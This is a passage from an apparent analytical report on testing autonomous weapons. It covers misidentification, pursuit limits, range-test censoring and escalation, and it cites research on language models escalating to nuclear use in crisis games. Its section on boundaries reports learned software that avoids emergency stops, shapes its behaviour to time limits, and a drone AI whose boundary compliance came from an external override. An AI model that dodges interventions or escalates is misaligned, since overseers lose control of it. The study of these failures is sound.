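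U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarizes the official findings, which attribute the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser Gettysburg did not press their objections hard enough. Press accounts of the investigation describe a worse situation. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and that nearly five minutes passed without an order to cease fire after someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us".

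The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on intermittent failures of the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and repeated losses of Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its mention of a malfunctioning IFF system. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million on fixing Aegis, the combat system that tracks threats and controls the ship's weapons.

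The captain decided to fire, and automation had a limited part in that decision. The investigation called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Investigators also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent it. Automation seems to have mattered earlier, by affecting what the crew could see. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote about the incident in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy released its report. He said the ship automatically queries a target before every shot and will not fire if it gets a friendly reply, but software faults delayed some of the replies that night. If that unofficial account is right, an automatic safeguard failed and gave no warning.

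The Gettysburg case therefore provides little evidence about how well an autonomous weapon would choose its targets, but it shows that the identification data such a weapon would depend on can deteriorate in combat without the users noticing. An autonomous weapon with the same faulty data might have fired sooner, but it might also have avoided the crew's mistake of believing that every friendly aircraft had landed.

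Lack of time together at sea was a bigger obstacle to finding these problems in advance than range safety was. A navy can fly its own jets toward a cruiser with a broken IFF system, provided the missiles cannot launch. The carrier group had planned to sail together for ten days before the deployment but got only two, because there were too few tankers to refuel the ships.

### Recognition in new terrain and under camouflage

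Learned recognition can become much less accurate when the scene changes. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, trained a neural network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images of two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8% of the time on new images of those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time on images of factory, urban and woodland scenes. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

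To find out why accuracy dropped in new scenes, Shaya repeated the experiment with the vehicles blanked out of the images. In the familiar scenes, a network given only the background identified the missing vehicle 75.6% of the time, because it had learned which patches of ground went with which vehicle. Relying on the background reduced accuracy in the new scenes, where a network given only the vehicles reached 30.8%, eight percentage points better than one given the whole image. Those eight points are a small part of the drop, so most of it must come from something else, such as changes in how the vehicles themselves appear.

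Another of Shaya's experiments is closer to the water truck problem. Shaya trained the network on 30 vehicle types from both a low and a steep radar angle, and on ten others from only the low one. When tested at the steep angle, 45 degrees away, the network identified the ten correctly only 9% of the time and labeled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types. It identified the 30 types correctly 68.6% of the time. Testers who brought only familiar vehicles to the range would see a moderately competent system and would not learn that it mistakes unfamiliar vehicles for familiar ones.

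Every vehicle was civilian, and the network had to choose one of the 40 names, with no option to answer "none of these", so these numbers aren't false-target rates. Many of its mistakes would be harmless in a weapon that only has to distinguish a car from a tank. A weapon with a high threshold might also not fire when the scene is unfamiliar. But Shaya's results give reason to doubt that an error rate that is low on one kind of terrain will stay low on another.

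Camouflage also makes vehicles much harder to identify. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. On a scale up to 100 that combines finding a vehicle with naming it correctly, the detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. It scored lowest, 54.1, on vehicles camouflaged with branches and leaves, and 75.4 on those with camouflage designed to work against several types of sensor. The vehicles were mostly close and clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The test used only 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles, so the exact figures are uncertain, and a system with more training data might do better.

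Neither experiment tested decoys or bad weather. Decoys would pose the opposite problem from camouflage, because the enemy builds them to look like targets and can put them next to things the weapon must not hit.

### Filling the range with stand-ins

Testers can put mannequins, decoys, and parked or remotely driven civilian vehicles on a cleared range without endangering anyone.

The reply is strong as far as numbers go. In the earlier example, increasing the stand-ins from three to 40 per run would produce 4,000 encounters over 100 runs. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one error rises from 14% to about 86%, so the testers would probably discover the fault.

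Much of this gain disappears if errors cluster and the range keeps using the same 40 vehicles. When one vehicle in 200 is a water truck, a random selection of 40 has only an 18% chance of including one. If it doesn't, repeating the runs won't reveal the fault. Replacing all 40 vehicles after every run would bring the chance of catching the fault back to about 86%, so variety can help more than extra runs. Borrowing 4,000 vehicles is expensive, but testers could at least change some of them regularly and look for the most confusing ones.

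The results also depend on how realistic the stand-ins are. A mannequin at air temperature looks quite unlike a person to an infrared camera, and it doesn't run or carry a child. If the weapon doesn't attack it, testers can't tell whether the software recognized a civilian or failed to detect anything of interest. Heating the mannequin and making it move would partly solve this.

Stein and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how much realism matters, though they used stand-ins to train a detector rather than to test it. Adding pictures with crude black bars over the vehicles raised the detector's score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 62.6. Adding pictures in which an AI image editor had painted on realistic camouflage raised it to 69.9. But the editor drew camouflage meant to defeat several sensors poorly, and on that type the detector scored 70.9 with the edited pictures and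 75.4 without them, though the results varied between runs. Crude substitutes can therefore be useful, but testers would need to check each kind, including synthetic scenes, against the real thing before relying on it.

The placement of the stand-ins can also reveal which is which. If the mock tanks always sit on dirt and the civilian cars on a road, software like Shaya's might tell them apart by the ground alone. Testers can check for this by swapping the vehicles' positions, or by blanking the vehicles out of the recorded images and seeing whether the software still labels the images correctly.

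Human operators pick up clues as well. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which also had Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Three weeks later, government auditors published a review of Aegis testing, based on interviews from before the accident. *Machine Failing* recounts that threats on the test range came only from a predictable area, and that crews knew a test was about to begin when aircraft left the area. They could therefore guess the direction, timing and type of the attack. Adding civilian aircraft to such a test would accomplish little if crews still knew when to expect an attack.

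For some weapons, testers could avoid stand-ins by mounting the sensors and software on an unarmed aircraft and flying it over a real town. The software would record what it would have attacked. A few flights could supply thousands of encounters with real people and vehicles, more than any range could. But a town at peace has few burning vehicles, fleeing crowds or soldiers trying to surrender, and enemy tanks are unlikely to be hidden there.

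## Pursuit beyond intended limits and tests stopped at the boundary

A commander may approve a strike on a tank in an open field, and half an hour later the tank may be parked beside a clinic. A weapon that is still following the tank has pursued it beyond the intended limits, but in a live test, range staff might have stopped the run before that point.

### What ends a pursuit

Designers can limit a pursuit by area and time, as expected under US policy, and by fuel and rules for what happens when the weapon loses its target or radio link.

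The mission area is a set of coordinates that the software compares with the weapon's estimated position, so the limit is only as accurate as that estimate. Jamming can make the estimate badly wrong. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* notes that Anduril's Ghost drone struggled in Ukraine when Russian forces jammed satellite navigation. If a jammed drone fell back on its motion sensors and its estimate drifted by 50 meters a minute, after 20 minutes it could be a kilometer outside its area while its log showed it inside. Testers would notice only if they compared the log with the range's radar tracks.

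A time limit needs a rule for when the clock starts. If a software fault restarts the clock whenever the weapon regains sight of its target, a ten-minute limit allows a chase of any length.

Fuel limits how long a weapon can chase a target even if its software fails, but it usually allows a much longer chase than a commander would want. The GARC, a 16-foot uncrewed speedboat that BlackSea Technologies builds for the US Navy, can follow a target by radar. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) gives its range as 700 nautical miles at 22 knots, or about 32 hours of pursuit.

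A target-loss rule sets how long the weapon keeps searching after the target disappears. A vehicle moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 2 km after three minutes, an area of about 13 square kilometers. After six minutes the area is about 50 square kilometers, and the weapon is more likely to find another vehicle and chase it instead. The problem is worse if developers trained the software to score hits with no penalty for time or distance, because nothing in its training would lead it to stop before it reaches a hard limit.

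Lost-link behavior is what the weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. It might return to base, circle, land or continue the attack. If it breaks off, the enemy can defeat every attack with a jammer, but if it continues, the operator can't call it back when the target drives into a town. Designers of a weapon like the V2U, which reportedly needs no link, have accepted the risk of not being able to call it back.

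### The Fire Scout flight of 2010

On August 2, 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, near Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff. The helicopter's software should have returned it to base, but the helicopter flew northwest toward Washington. It covered about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the capital's restricted airspace, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) reports that it flew unguided for more than half an hour. The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station.

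The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that the error combined with a user's action. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but that total is weak evidence about this fault. The relevant figure is how often the link had dropped after the same user action, which may have been zero.

The lost-link program, itself a safety measure, failed. The backup control station worked, but only after the helicopter had left the test area. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* says the Navy also notified the Federal Aviation Administration, and there were no reported conflicts with crewed aircraft. FlightGlobal mentions no attempt to bring the helicopter down. Afterward the Navy grounded all six Fire Scouts, according to Federal News Network's *U.S. Navy drove violates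 airspace*, then restricted their use and modified the software.

The Fire Scout flight shows why lost-link behavior is hard to test safely, although the helicopter was not pursuing anything. If the range had destroyed it as soon as the link dropped, the Navy might never have found the fault. The Navy found it because a helicopter with a maximum weight of 3,150 pounds kept flying with nobody in control, and a range safety office cannot plan to repeat that near a city.

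### Drone boats off California

In August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents in US Navy tests of autonomous boats. In one, that July, a boat built by the defense company Saronic stalled off the California coast. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a BlackSea boat hit the stalled boat's side at speed, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water.

The earlier accident happened on June 23, when a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of a harbor. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that an "inadvertent command" started the vessel's engine. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy ended the test early, held a safety stand-down and added new procedures.

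A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of those suppliers.

The July collision hurt nobody because neither boat had a crew and the area had been cleared of people, but whatever should have stopped the moving boat failed to do so. In June, the trial's safety arrangements hardly applied, because the danger arose during a tow, when a person was right beside a machine that everyone presumably thought was off.

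Stopping a vehicle can also create a hazard. In May 2025 the Navy was launching 30 drone boats that used Anduril's software when more than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically idled. According to the Wall Street Journal account reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the drifting boats endangered other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them in. Idling is a sensible response to bad instructions, but a test range that relies on it also has to stop everything else that is moving.

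The boats remained in use despite these setbacks. The Jerusalem Post reported that by March 2026, GARCs had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles on patrol in the US campaign against Iran. That averages about five knots, so they can have spent few of those hours in high-speed chases.

### What a stopped run can show

Suppose testers run 50 pursuits, each starting at the center of a circular range with a radius of 10 km. They record how far from the start the weapon gets before it breaks off on its own. In 46 runs it breaks off inside the range, at an average of 3 km from the start. In the other four, testers stop it at the boundary.

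Statisticians call the four stopped runs right-censored. They know that each pursuit would have passed 10 km, but not by how much. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed largely for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can use this partial information. If *f*(*d*) is the probability density of breaking off at distance *d*, and *S*(10) is the probability of passing 10 km, then the likelihood of the whole data set is

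*f*(*d*₁) × *f*(*d*₂) × … × *f*(*d*₄₆) × *S*(10)⁴

The best estimate of *S*(10) is 4 ÷ 50, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 19%. But the formula does not depend on the distribution of pursuit distances beyond 10 km. The data are therefore equally likely for any two weapons that behave the same up to the boundary, however differently they behave after it, and no estimator can distinguish them without an added assumption.

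The table shows how much the assumption matters if the weapon has enough fuel to go 60 km.

| Assumption about the four stopped pursuits | Share of all pursuits passing 20 km | Average pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| They would have ended just past the boundary | 0% | 3.6 km |
| They would have kept ending at the same rate per kilometer as before | 0.6% | 3.9 km |
| They would have continued until the fuel ran out | 8% | 7.6 km |

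The middle row could be badly wrong, even though a constant rate predicts both the 3 km average and the number of stopped runs almost exactly. The four long pursuits may have a different cause, such as a fault that disables the target-loss rule, in which case the weapon would never break off pursuit.

Cancer researchers have the same problem when they estimate how many patients a treatment has cured. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a study ends too early, patients who will relapse later look just like patients who never will. In its method, researchers fit a curve of a chosen shape and calculate how much longer the study would have to run. The result depends on choosing the right shape, and *On estimating the time to statistical cure* warns that even a model that fits well may extrapolate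 poorly.

Researchers can check an extrapolation against longer records, if these exist. *Comparing Survival Extrapolation within All-Cause and Relative Survival Frameworks* describes cutting off 40 years of Swedish cancer data after two to ten years, extrapolating from the early data and comparing the results with the actual outcomes. Weapons testers could do the same with pursuits recorded on a larger test range, but only for a weapon that has already flown there.

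Runs stopped by a human monitor are harder to interpret than runs stopped at a fixed distance. The usual methods assume that censoring is "non-informative". *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* explains that this means the time of the stop gives no further information about what would have happened next. Monitors tend to violate this assumption because they stop the runs that worry them. Suppose 20 of 50 pursuits are still going at 5 km, and a monitor stops ten of them. Of the ten left alone, two pass 10 km. The standard estimate assumes that the same share of the stopped runs would have done so, and again puts the proportion of all pursuits passing 10 km at 8%. If the monitor correctly picked out ten that would have passed 10 km, the true figure is 12 out of 50, or 24%.

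### Boundaries the software knows about

All these calculations assume that the boundary did not affect the weapon's behavior before the weapon reached it. That may be false if the geofence is part of the navigation software, or if the software learned by trial and error and its behavior was influenced by where its training runs ended.

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used toolkit for this kind of training, distinguishes termination, where the task is over, from truncation, where the run is stopped before the task is over. A program driving in a simulated race should plan for exactly the set number of laps if the race ends in termination, but should drive as though the race will continue if it ends in truncation. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated one-legged robot that was given the time remaining. It learned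 to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end to gain distance, which would have left it on the ground if the run had continued.

Emergency stops can have a similar effect. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, stopped a simulated lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. Software trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground altogether. In another experiment, the researchers did not penalize stops but treated each one as the end of the task. The software still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. A drone trained this way might turn back before the edge of the test range and appear to respect its limits, but this would be weak evidence that it would also turn back in places without such an edge.

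An external boundary avoids most of this problem. Johns Hopkins University's TACE system sits between a drone's autonomy software and its autopilot. If the drone is about to leave its airspace or loses contact with the ground, TACE cuts off the software's commands and sends the drone to circle at a safe location, as Edwards Air Force Base's *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* explains.

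People can still credit the wrong part of the system for a good result. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* describes a flight at Eglin Air Force Base in which TACE took over each time a drone approached the boundary, and concludes that the drone's AI "made the right decision". But TACE turned the drone around, so the flight is good evidence that TACE works. If anything, it suggests that the AI would have crossed the boundary. If troops will use the drone without TACE, the AI's behavior is what matters.

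### Larger ranges, open water and recorded plans

A larger range would let some stopped runs finish. Tripling the radius from 10 km to 30 km would show whether the four long pursuits end at 12 km or keep going, but it would multiply the area to clear by nine, and only about one run in 12 would use the extra ground. Testers can get part of the benefit without clearing more land by shrinking the weapon's limit. If they set its mission area to 3 km on a 10 km range, a weapon that ignores the limit can travel up to 7 km past it before they stop the run, and they can record a clear failure instead of a censored run. This assumes that the software treats a 3 km limit like a 30 km one, which is plausible for a written rule but less so for learned behavior.

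The open ocean offers much more room. Seven companies began testing uncrewed systems at sea in summer 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026). But a GARC could end up anywhere in a circle of about 1.5 million square nautical miles. Nobody could clear an area that large, so testers would still need a way to stop the boat.

Testing in shared water also risks collisions. In August 2024, a recreational boat on Lake Erie ran over a 16-foot uncrewed vessel that was collecting water samples for a US government agency. The collision caused $186,000 in damage to the uncrewed vessel and $100,000 to the other boat, according to Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*. Investigators found that the uncrewed vessel was hard to detect and lacked proper monitoring, according to Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed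 Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*. Testers can avoid other boats by going farther out, but then they learn less about whether a boat would chase its target into a crowded harbor.

Testers can also record what the weapon was about to do when the range stopped it, which costs far less than either option. A device in TACE's position already receives each command, so it could log the ones it blocks. Suppose the logs in the example show that three of the four stopped weapons had already begun to break off pursuit. If the weapons would have stuck to their plans, the estimated share of pursuits that would have continued well past the boundary falls from as much as 8% to about 2%.

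Waymo, the driverless car company, does something similar when a human driver takes over from its software. Its engineers simulate what the car would have done next, but *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) says these simulations cover only a few seconds. That is often long enough to tell whether there would have been a crash. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) adds that the answer depends on correctly predicting how people would have reacted to the car.

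A pursuit can last many minutes, but a drone flying at 100 km/h with a ten-second plan has planned less than 300 meters ahead, and it may change that plan as soon as the target turns to escape. Some learned software has no plan beyond its next command. Testers would learn more if the log also recorded how much time remained before the weapon's time limit, where the weapon estimated it was relative to its mission area, and which rule, if any, was about to end the chase. If a weapon reaches the test boundary with none of its limits close to taking effect, testers have reason to investigate, even though they can't say how far it would have gone.

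## Escalation and encounters with a real adversary

A larger range can let a pursuit run to its end, but it doesn't help testers study escalation, which requires an opponent who responds. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery in 2003 because its radar had locked onto the plane. A target drone on a test range would not have fired when the radar locked onto it.

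### A two-sided model

Suppose that sides A and B each answer the other's last action, and that the size of an action can be expressed as a number, such as how many missiles a side fires. A side's gain is the size of its reply divided by the size of the action it is answering. If A's gain is *a* and B's is *b*, then a round in which each side replies once multiplies the violence by *ab*. After *n* rounds, an opening action of size *x* has become

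*x* × (*ab*)ⁿ

If both gains are 1.2, the exchange grows by a factor of 1.44 a round, or about sixfold in five rounds. Neither side has to be especially aggressive. If both weapons were programmed to match the other side's fire exactly, but their sensors overcounted incoming fire by 20%, the gains would still be 1.2.

The table shows a weapon with a gain of 1.2 against four opponents, starting from an action of size 1.

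| Opponent's gain | Growth per round | Size after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (scripted target) | × 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | × 0.84 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | × 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | × 1.44 | 6.2 |

The weapon is identical in every row, so testers cannot tell which row they will get by inspecting the weapon alone. A weapon with a gain of 0.9 always replies with less force than it received, but the exchange will still grow if the opponent's gain is 1.2.

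A scripted opponent on a range has a gain of zero, because it follows its plan whatever the weapon does. The exchange ends with the weapon's first reply, however many times the trial is repeated. Testers can still measure the weapon's own gain by scripting provocations of different sizes. They might find, for example, that the weapon replies mildly to one shot and very heavily to five. But they still don't know the enemy's gain. If intelligence analysts put it between 0.7 and 1.2, the violence after five rounds could be anywhere from less than half to six times its original level.

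The speed of replies affects how long people have to step in. Five rounds contain ten replies, which take 30 seconds at three seconds each, or 20 minutes if an officer spends two minutes reviewing each one. The growth per round may be the same in both cases.

The model leaves out a lot, including that weapons run out of ammunition, that either side may attack without provocation, and that escalation often means attacking a new kind of target rather than firing more shots. It explains why one-sided tests miss escalation but can't forecast a war.

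### The 2010 stock market crash

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, compares rapid escalation between machines to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10% in minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that an automated program had set off the crash by making a very large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale, and prices fell rapidly.

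Scharre argues that rival militaries' weapons could interact in a similar way. Competitors don't share their algorithms, so nobody can check beforehand how two of them will behave together, and the interaction may be over before a person understands it. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when a price moves too quickly, and they tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Battlefields have no such fail-safes, as Foreign Policy (2018) points out. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre raised the possibility of a "flash war" that people would struggle to control. CNAS (2021) adds that a war fought at such a pace could be harder to end.

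Scharre's example of a human circuit breaker is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov thought a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. In the model's terms, his response to the false attack had a gain of zero, although nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported it as real.

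One weakness of the comparison with the stock market is that investigators still dispute the cause of the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation, and a senior official at another regulator called the trader's conduct "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. If so, the crash was partly a case of a person exploiting machines. Scharre acknowledges the dispute, and a military would hardly find that explanation more comforting than one in which the machines caused the crash on their own.

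Weapons are also slower than trading programs. A program can place another order almost instantly, but a drone has to fly to its target and carries few munitions. In a 2020 article on autonomous weapons and deterrence, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation says cyber and missile defense systems decide at machine speed, but judges that loitering munitions are usually slow enough for people to stay involved. A flash war therefore seems more plausible between warships already within range of each other than between drone fleets 100 kilometers apart.

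A military can also limit how much its own weapon fires. Suppose programmers forbid the weapon to fire more than three missiles without a person's approval. An opponent with a gain of 1.2 would then answer with at most 3.6 missiles' worth of force, and the exchange would stop growing. Testers can check this limit by having a scripted opponent stage a provocation large enough to trigger it. But an enemy who learns of the limit can attack with more missiles than the weapon is allowed to answer without approval.

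A more basic objection is that nobody has historical data on autonomous weapons in a crisis. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, accepts that analysts could mistake projections for data, but replies that defense planners have long relied on evidence-based predictions. That is a fair defense of studying the problem, but it doesn't give testers an estimate of how likely a flash war is.

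### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organization, studied the problem with a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future conflict in East Asia where both sides had many autonomous systems. The players could change how much autonomy their systems had, and sometimes did so to signal resolve.

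According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, China's AI decision-support system sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleets near the Senkaku Islands, and the fleets withdrew. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

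RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the foundation's account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much as speed. The United States couldn't interpret the blockade, and China may have considered attacks on uncrewed craft low-risk because nobody would die. The gain from an attack can therefore depend on whether people are aboard the target. A trial against an uncrewed target drone won't reveal this.

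RAND also found that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines are in harm's way, and more likely when machines make the decisions and people are in harm's way. Japan and the United States mostly took the first approach, and China took the second. But the more cautious approach let China decide when to escalate, so a military may have reasons to accept the riskier one.

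A single game can't establish how often any of this would happen, and the machines' behavior depended on what the people running it imagined. RAND recommended evaluating the escalatory potential of new systems. Ordinary combat wargames may be the wrong tool for this. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against reusing them to study escalation control, because political questions require different information from military ones.

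### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also run crisis games in which large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, replace the human players. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had eight copies of one model each run a fictional country for 14 turns. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The study tested five models, all now obsolete, and ran ten simulations of each model in each of three scenarios.

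All five models escalated to some degree, even in a scenario that began with no conflict, and the researchers' escalation score sometimes jumped by more than 50% in one turn. Nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2% of actions for the four models with safety training, and about 7% for the one without it. Rivera and colleagues called the study a proof of concept. Every country in a simulation used the same model, so the researchers couldn't see how a model behaved against a different kind of opponent.

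Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, paired different models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. On each turn, each side announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding something to the other side.

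How far the same crisis escalated varied widely with which models played it. Payne ranked actions on a scale up to 1,000, where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons. In a crisis over an alliance, the game between Claude and Gemini reached 850, a threat of strategic nuclear attack. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575. GPT-5.2 against a copy of itself never went above 125 in 40 turns, and this was the only one of the 21 games without nuclear use. If Payne had tested GPT-5.2 only against itself in that crisis, the scenario would have looked fairly safe.

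These games also show a limit of the two-sided model, which is that a low gain on one side doesn't restrain an opponent that escalates for other reasons. GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in the alliance crisis, so Claude must have climbed to 575 without a matching provocation.

GPT-5.2's restraint also depended on the setting. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

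The high rate of nuclear use may be due as much to the game as to the models. Payne's rules give territory to the side that takes the more forceful action, in proportion to the difference in force, and a side with enough territory wins. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let models write their own moves and set their own goals. The models avoided war in two versions of a border crisis. When League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they don't claim to know the cause. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, put more weight on the training text, since books on nuclear strategy discuss threats much more than backing down.

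Other studies report milder behavior. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with human players in four crisis simulations. The models chose much as people did at first but diverged later, and they mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most conflicts ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Human players can escalate further than that. The 1983 American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025).

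A model's answers can also change while the situation stays the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. But when the researchers asked the same question five times with the options reordered, all five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts. The paper also cites *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

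These studies are weak evidence about a weapon's control software. A language model playing a president reads a written briefing and picks a policy, whereas a drone's controller turns sensor readings into steering commands and target choices, and is unlikely to have been trained on books about deterrence. Even for governments, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) disclaims any direct generalization from such games to how states behave. The studies are more relevant to language models that advise military staff. For weapons testers, they are mainly useful as a warning about test design, because changing the opponent, the deadline or the goal can turn a peaceful game into a violent one.

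### Opponents who hide, spoof and provoke

An enemy also has reasons to cause a weapon's mistakes. Scharre distinguishes hacking from spoofing (sending false data) and from "behavioral hacking" (exploiting predictable behavior without breaking into anything). Suppose a drone boat fires at anything that approaches faster than 30 knots. An enemy could send a fast uncrewed boat toward it with a ferry close behind. If the drone boat hits the ferry, it may still have followed its programming. Senator Gallego warned about this kind of manufactured incident.

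Error rates measured on a range don't predict how often a weapon will fail against an enemy who can exploit its faults. Suppose a weapon mishandles one situation in 10,000. If testers stage 500 randomly chosen encounters, they have about a 5% chance of seeing the fault. An enemy who discovers it can recreate the situation in every encounter.

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes Edward Geist's argument that AI could become a "fog of war machine" by improving military deception. Geist thinks this could help nuclear deterrence hold, since neither side could be confident of finding and destroying the other's weapons. But the same deception would give an autonomous weapon worse information about what it is shooting at.

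Testers can bring in a red team, a group that plays the enemy and may jam, deceive or bait the weapon as it likes. Unlike a script, a red team can respond to what the weapon does. If its members have studied the weapon's software, they may find faults faster than a real enemy would, and a clean result against them is much better evidence than one against a scripted target. But a red team still can't return live fire, and its members tend to share the training and assumptions of the military that built the weapon.

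Computer-generated opponents can respond too, but they depend on their designers' assumptions about the enemy. In the wargame described in NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), players from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russian team. Nobody scripted the outcome, but the AI evaluated its options using the designers' model of Russian priorities.

### What secrecy keeps off the range

Secrecy makes it harder to give a red team realistic equipment. If testers broadcast a copy of a secret enemy jammer's signal on an open range, a foreign satellite or ship might record it, and the enemy would learn that the jammer was no longer secret. Testers also risk exposing their own side's best jammers and decoys if they use them, though these might be the hardest test available for the weapon. An observer could also learn how the weapon reacts to jamming and plan an attack around that reaction.

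Testers can jam a weapon in a shielded indoor chamber, which keeps signals from escaping, but the weapon can't fly or chase anything there. They can also feed the jamming signal directly into the weapon's receiver during a flight, without broadcasting it. This tests how the software responds to the signal, but it bypasses the antenna and won't affect other nearby weapons and operators unless testers equip them the same way.

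Shielding doesn't help with countermeasures that intelligence officers haven't discovered. Militaries can learn something from peacetime encounters, such as when one side's drones shadow the other's ships. But players in RAND's wargame changed their systems' autonomy settings during the conflict, and real commanders could do the same. How an enemy's weapons respond on a peacetime patrol may therefore be a poor guide to how strongly they would respond in a war.

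## How many clean trials it would take

Even if testers could stage everything a weapon will meet in war on a range, including a capable enemy, they would still have to decide how many trials without a failure are enough. The number depends mainly on how rare failures need to be.

### The bound from clean trials

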